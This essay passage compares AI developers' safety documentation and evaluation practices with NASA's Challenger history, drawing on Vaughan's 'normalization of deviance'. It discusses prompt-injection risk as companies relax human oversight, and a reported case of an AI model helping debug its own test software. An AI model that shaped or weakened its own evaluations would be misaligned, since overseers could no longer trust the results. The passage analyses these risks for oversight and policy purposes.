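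If a developer keeps only the final system card, nobody can tell whether a missing caveat was removed or never written. The Commission could compare Thiokol's detailed warning about cold in February 1985 with the brief entry that reached headquarters two weeks later because both versions still existed. Developers usually delete drafts for innocent reasons, and keeping everything makes documents harder to search and leaks more dangerous. A reasonable compromise would be to freeze, on the day of a release, everything the approvers received, including earlier versions of the main reports and any messages in which they made the decision.

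Several bodies could compel a developer to produce such a file. The EU's AI Office and the Federal Trade Commission can demand documents, courts can order them in a lawsuit, and Congress and state attorneys general can issue subpoenas. A foreign government such as Australia's may find it harder to enforce a demand for records held in California. Companies can also withhold some communications with their lawyers, which gives them a reason to run internal inquiries through a law firm. None of these bodies has the Commission's combination of a single accident to explain, a deadline and an expectation that the evidence will end up in a public archive. Retention laws cover some of the material, but the rest may be gone before anyone demands it.

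### Testing the comparisons with NASA

Several commentators have compared AI developers with NASA, usually using Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance". Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* discusses an essay about prompt injection by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger argues that companies let AI systems act on unreliable output, see that it usually goes well, and gradually drop human oversight. They then mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

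This closely resembles Marshall's reasoning about flights that came back safely, but it leaves out an important part of Vaughan's argument. Willison describes deviance as ignoring safety protocols or relaxing standards. Vaughan concluded that NASA's staff had mostly followed their protocols, and that the standards had changed through the official process. An audit for violations should catch AI companies breaking their own rules, but if they are drifting in the way Vaughan described, auditors could find nothing wrong unless they compared decisions over several years. NASA also had a visible warning because damaged rings came back from many flights, whereas an AI system that could have been attacked but wasn't may show no damage.

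*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 essay, makes a more specific charge against Anthropic. The company disclosed in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped debug the software used to test it, under time pressure. The essay compares this with O-ring erosion because in both cases the organisation documented a risk and carried on. It also argues that every release without a catastrophe makes the next inadequate evaluation seem normal.

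The conflict of interest is real, and the essay is right to propose that a separate team check any test software the model has worked on. But one disclosure is not enough to show normalisation. Vaughan found that, launch after launch, engineers noticed damage, analysed it, accepted it and then used the safe flight as a precedent. Showing the same pattern at Anthropic would take several system cards in which models did more and more of the work on test software while the company's checks stayed the same or weakened.

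The essay also accuses Anthropic of breaking a promise to define its ASL-4 safeguards before reaching ASL-3. In March 2025, almost two months before it released its first model under ASL-3, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance. Whether it had already broken the promise depends on how far it had got with that model by March. Outsiders can't easily establish that, whereas an O-ring waiver would have been dated and would have named the part it covered.

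The essay makes Apollo look better than it was, which the case for independent testing does not require. It contrasts NASA's 20-month pause after the Apollo 1 fire with a Soviet program that it says never paused, but the Soviet Union flew no cosmonauts for 18 months after Vladimir Komarov died on Soyuz 1 in 1967. NASA also changed its careful sequence of missions when the lunar module was late, and sent Apollo 8 around the Moon without one.

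### Whether the paperwork reassured people

NASA had almost all of this paperwork before the accident and launched anyway. The paperwork may even have made things worse. Vaughan found that more than 700 Shuttle parts had the same failure rating as the boosters, so words like "catastrophe" had become routine and warnings that used them did not stand out. Issues that people had argued over all day at lower levels got two pages and ten minutes at the top readiness review. In her view, the reviews ratified the decision to fly with damaged O-rings when they should have reversed it. A booster project manager told her in 1992 that his staff had been "getting buried under all this stuff" as launches became more frequent.

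AI developers could easily repeat this. If staff have to fill in the same forms for a new model every few weeks, they may start copying their answers from the last set, and executives may take the completed forms as evidence that someone has thought about the risk.

NASA did partly correct itself after the first failure, which defenders of records can cite in their favour. It redesigned the joint, and none of the 110 later Shuttle flights was lost to a booster leak. But film and wreckage would probably have been enough to identify the joint. The documents were needed to show how managers had come to accept the damage, and NASA was much less successful at correcting that. Vaughan heard nothing from its officials after her book appeared in 1996. As she recounts in *NASA Revisited*, the Columbia investigators called her to testify seven years later, and she wrote a chapter of their report. The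 archive helped them recognise a familiar pattern, but only after seven more people had died. Learning from the first failure is also a poor plan for the worst harms defined in AI frameworks, which start at thousands of deaths.

Another reply, which was also the Commission's view, is that the files were good enough and the fault lay in the information that reached top managers. This fits what happened the night before the launch, when nobody told Arnold Aldrich or Jesse Moore about Thiokol's objection. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the Commission's work later in 1986, disagreed, blaming poor technical decisions by top NASA and contractor staff over several years more than poor communication.

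Considerable evidence in the files supports the House committee. In January 1984 James Abrahamson, then head of space flight at headquarters, wrote to Marshall that NASA was flying booster motors whose basic design and test results it did not understand well. He did not mention the O-rings, but in April the agency's deputy administrator, Hans Mark, ordered a formal review of the joint seals. The response was due by the end of May 1984, but headquarters did not receive the final version until 19 August 1985, and the Shuttle kept flying in the meantime.

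Better reporting might well have stopped Challenger's last launch, but neither that nor more paperwork would have fixed the joint while senior officials were willing to wait more than a year for an answer. A rule against flying while an answer to a safety question from headquarters was overdue might have helped, and an AI developer could apply the same rule to its releases.
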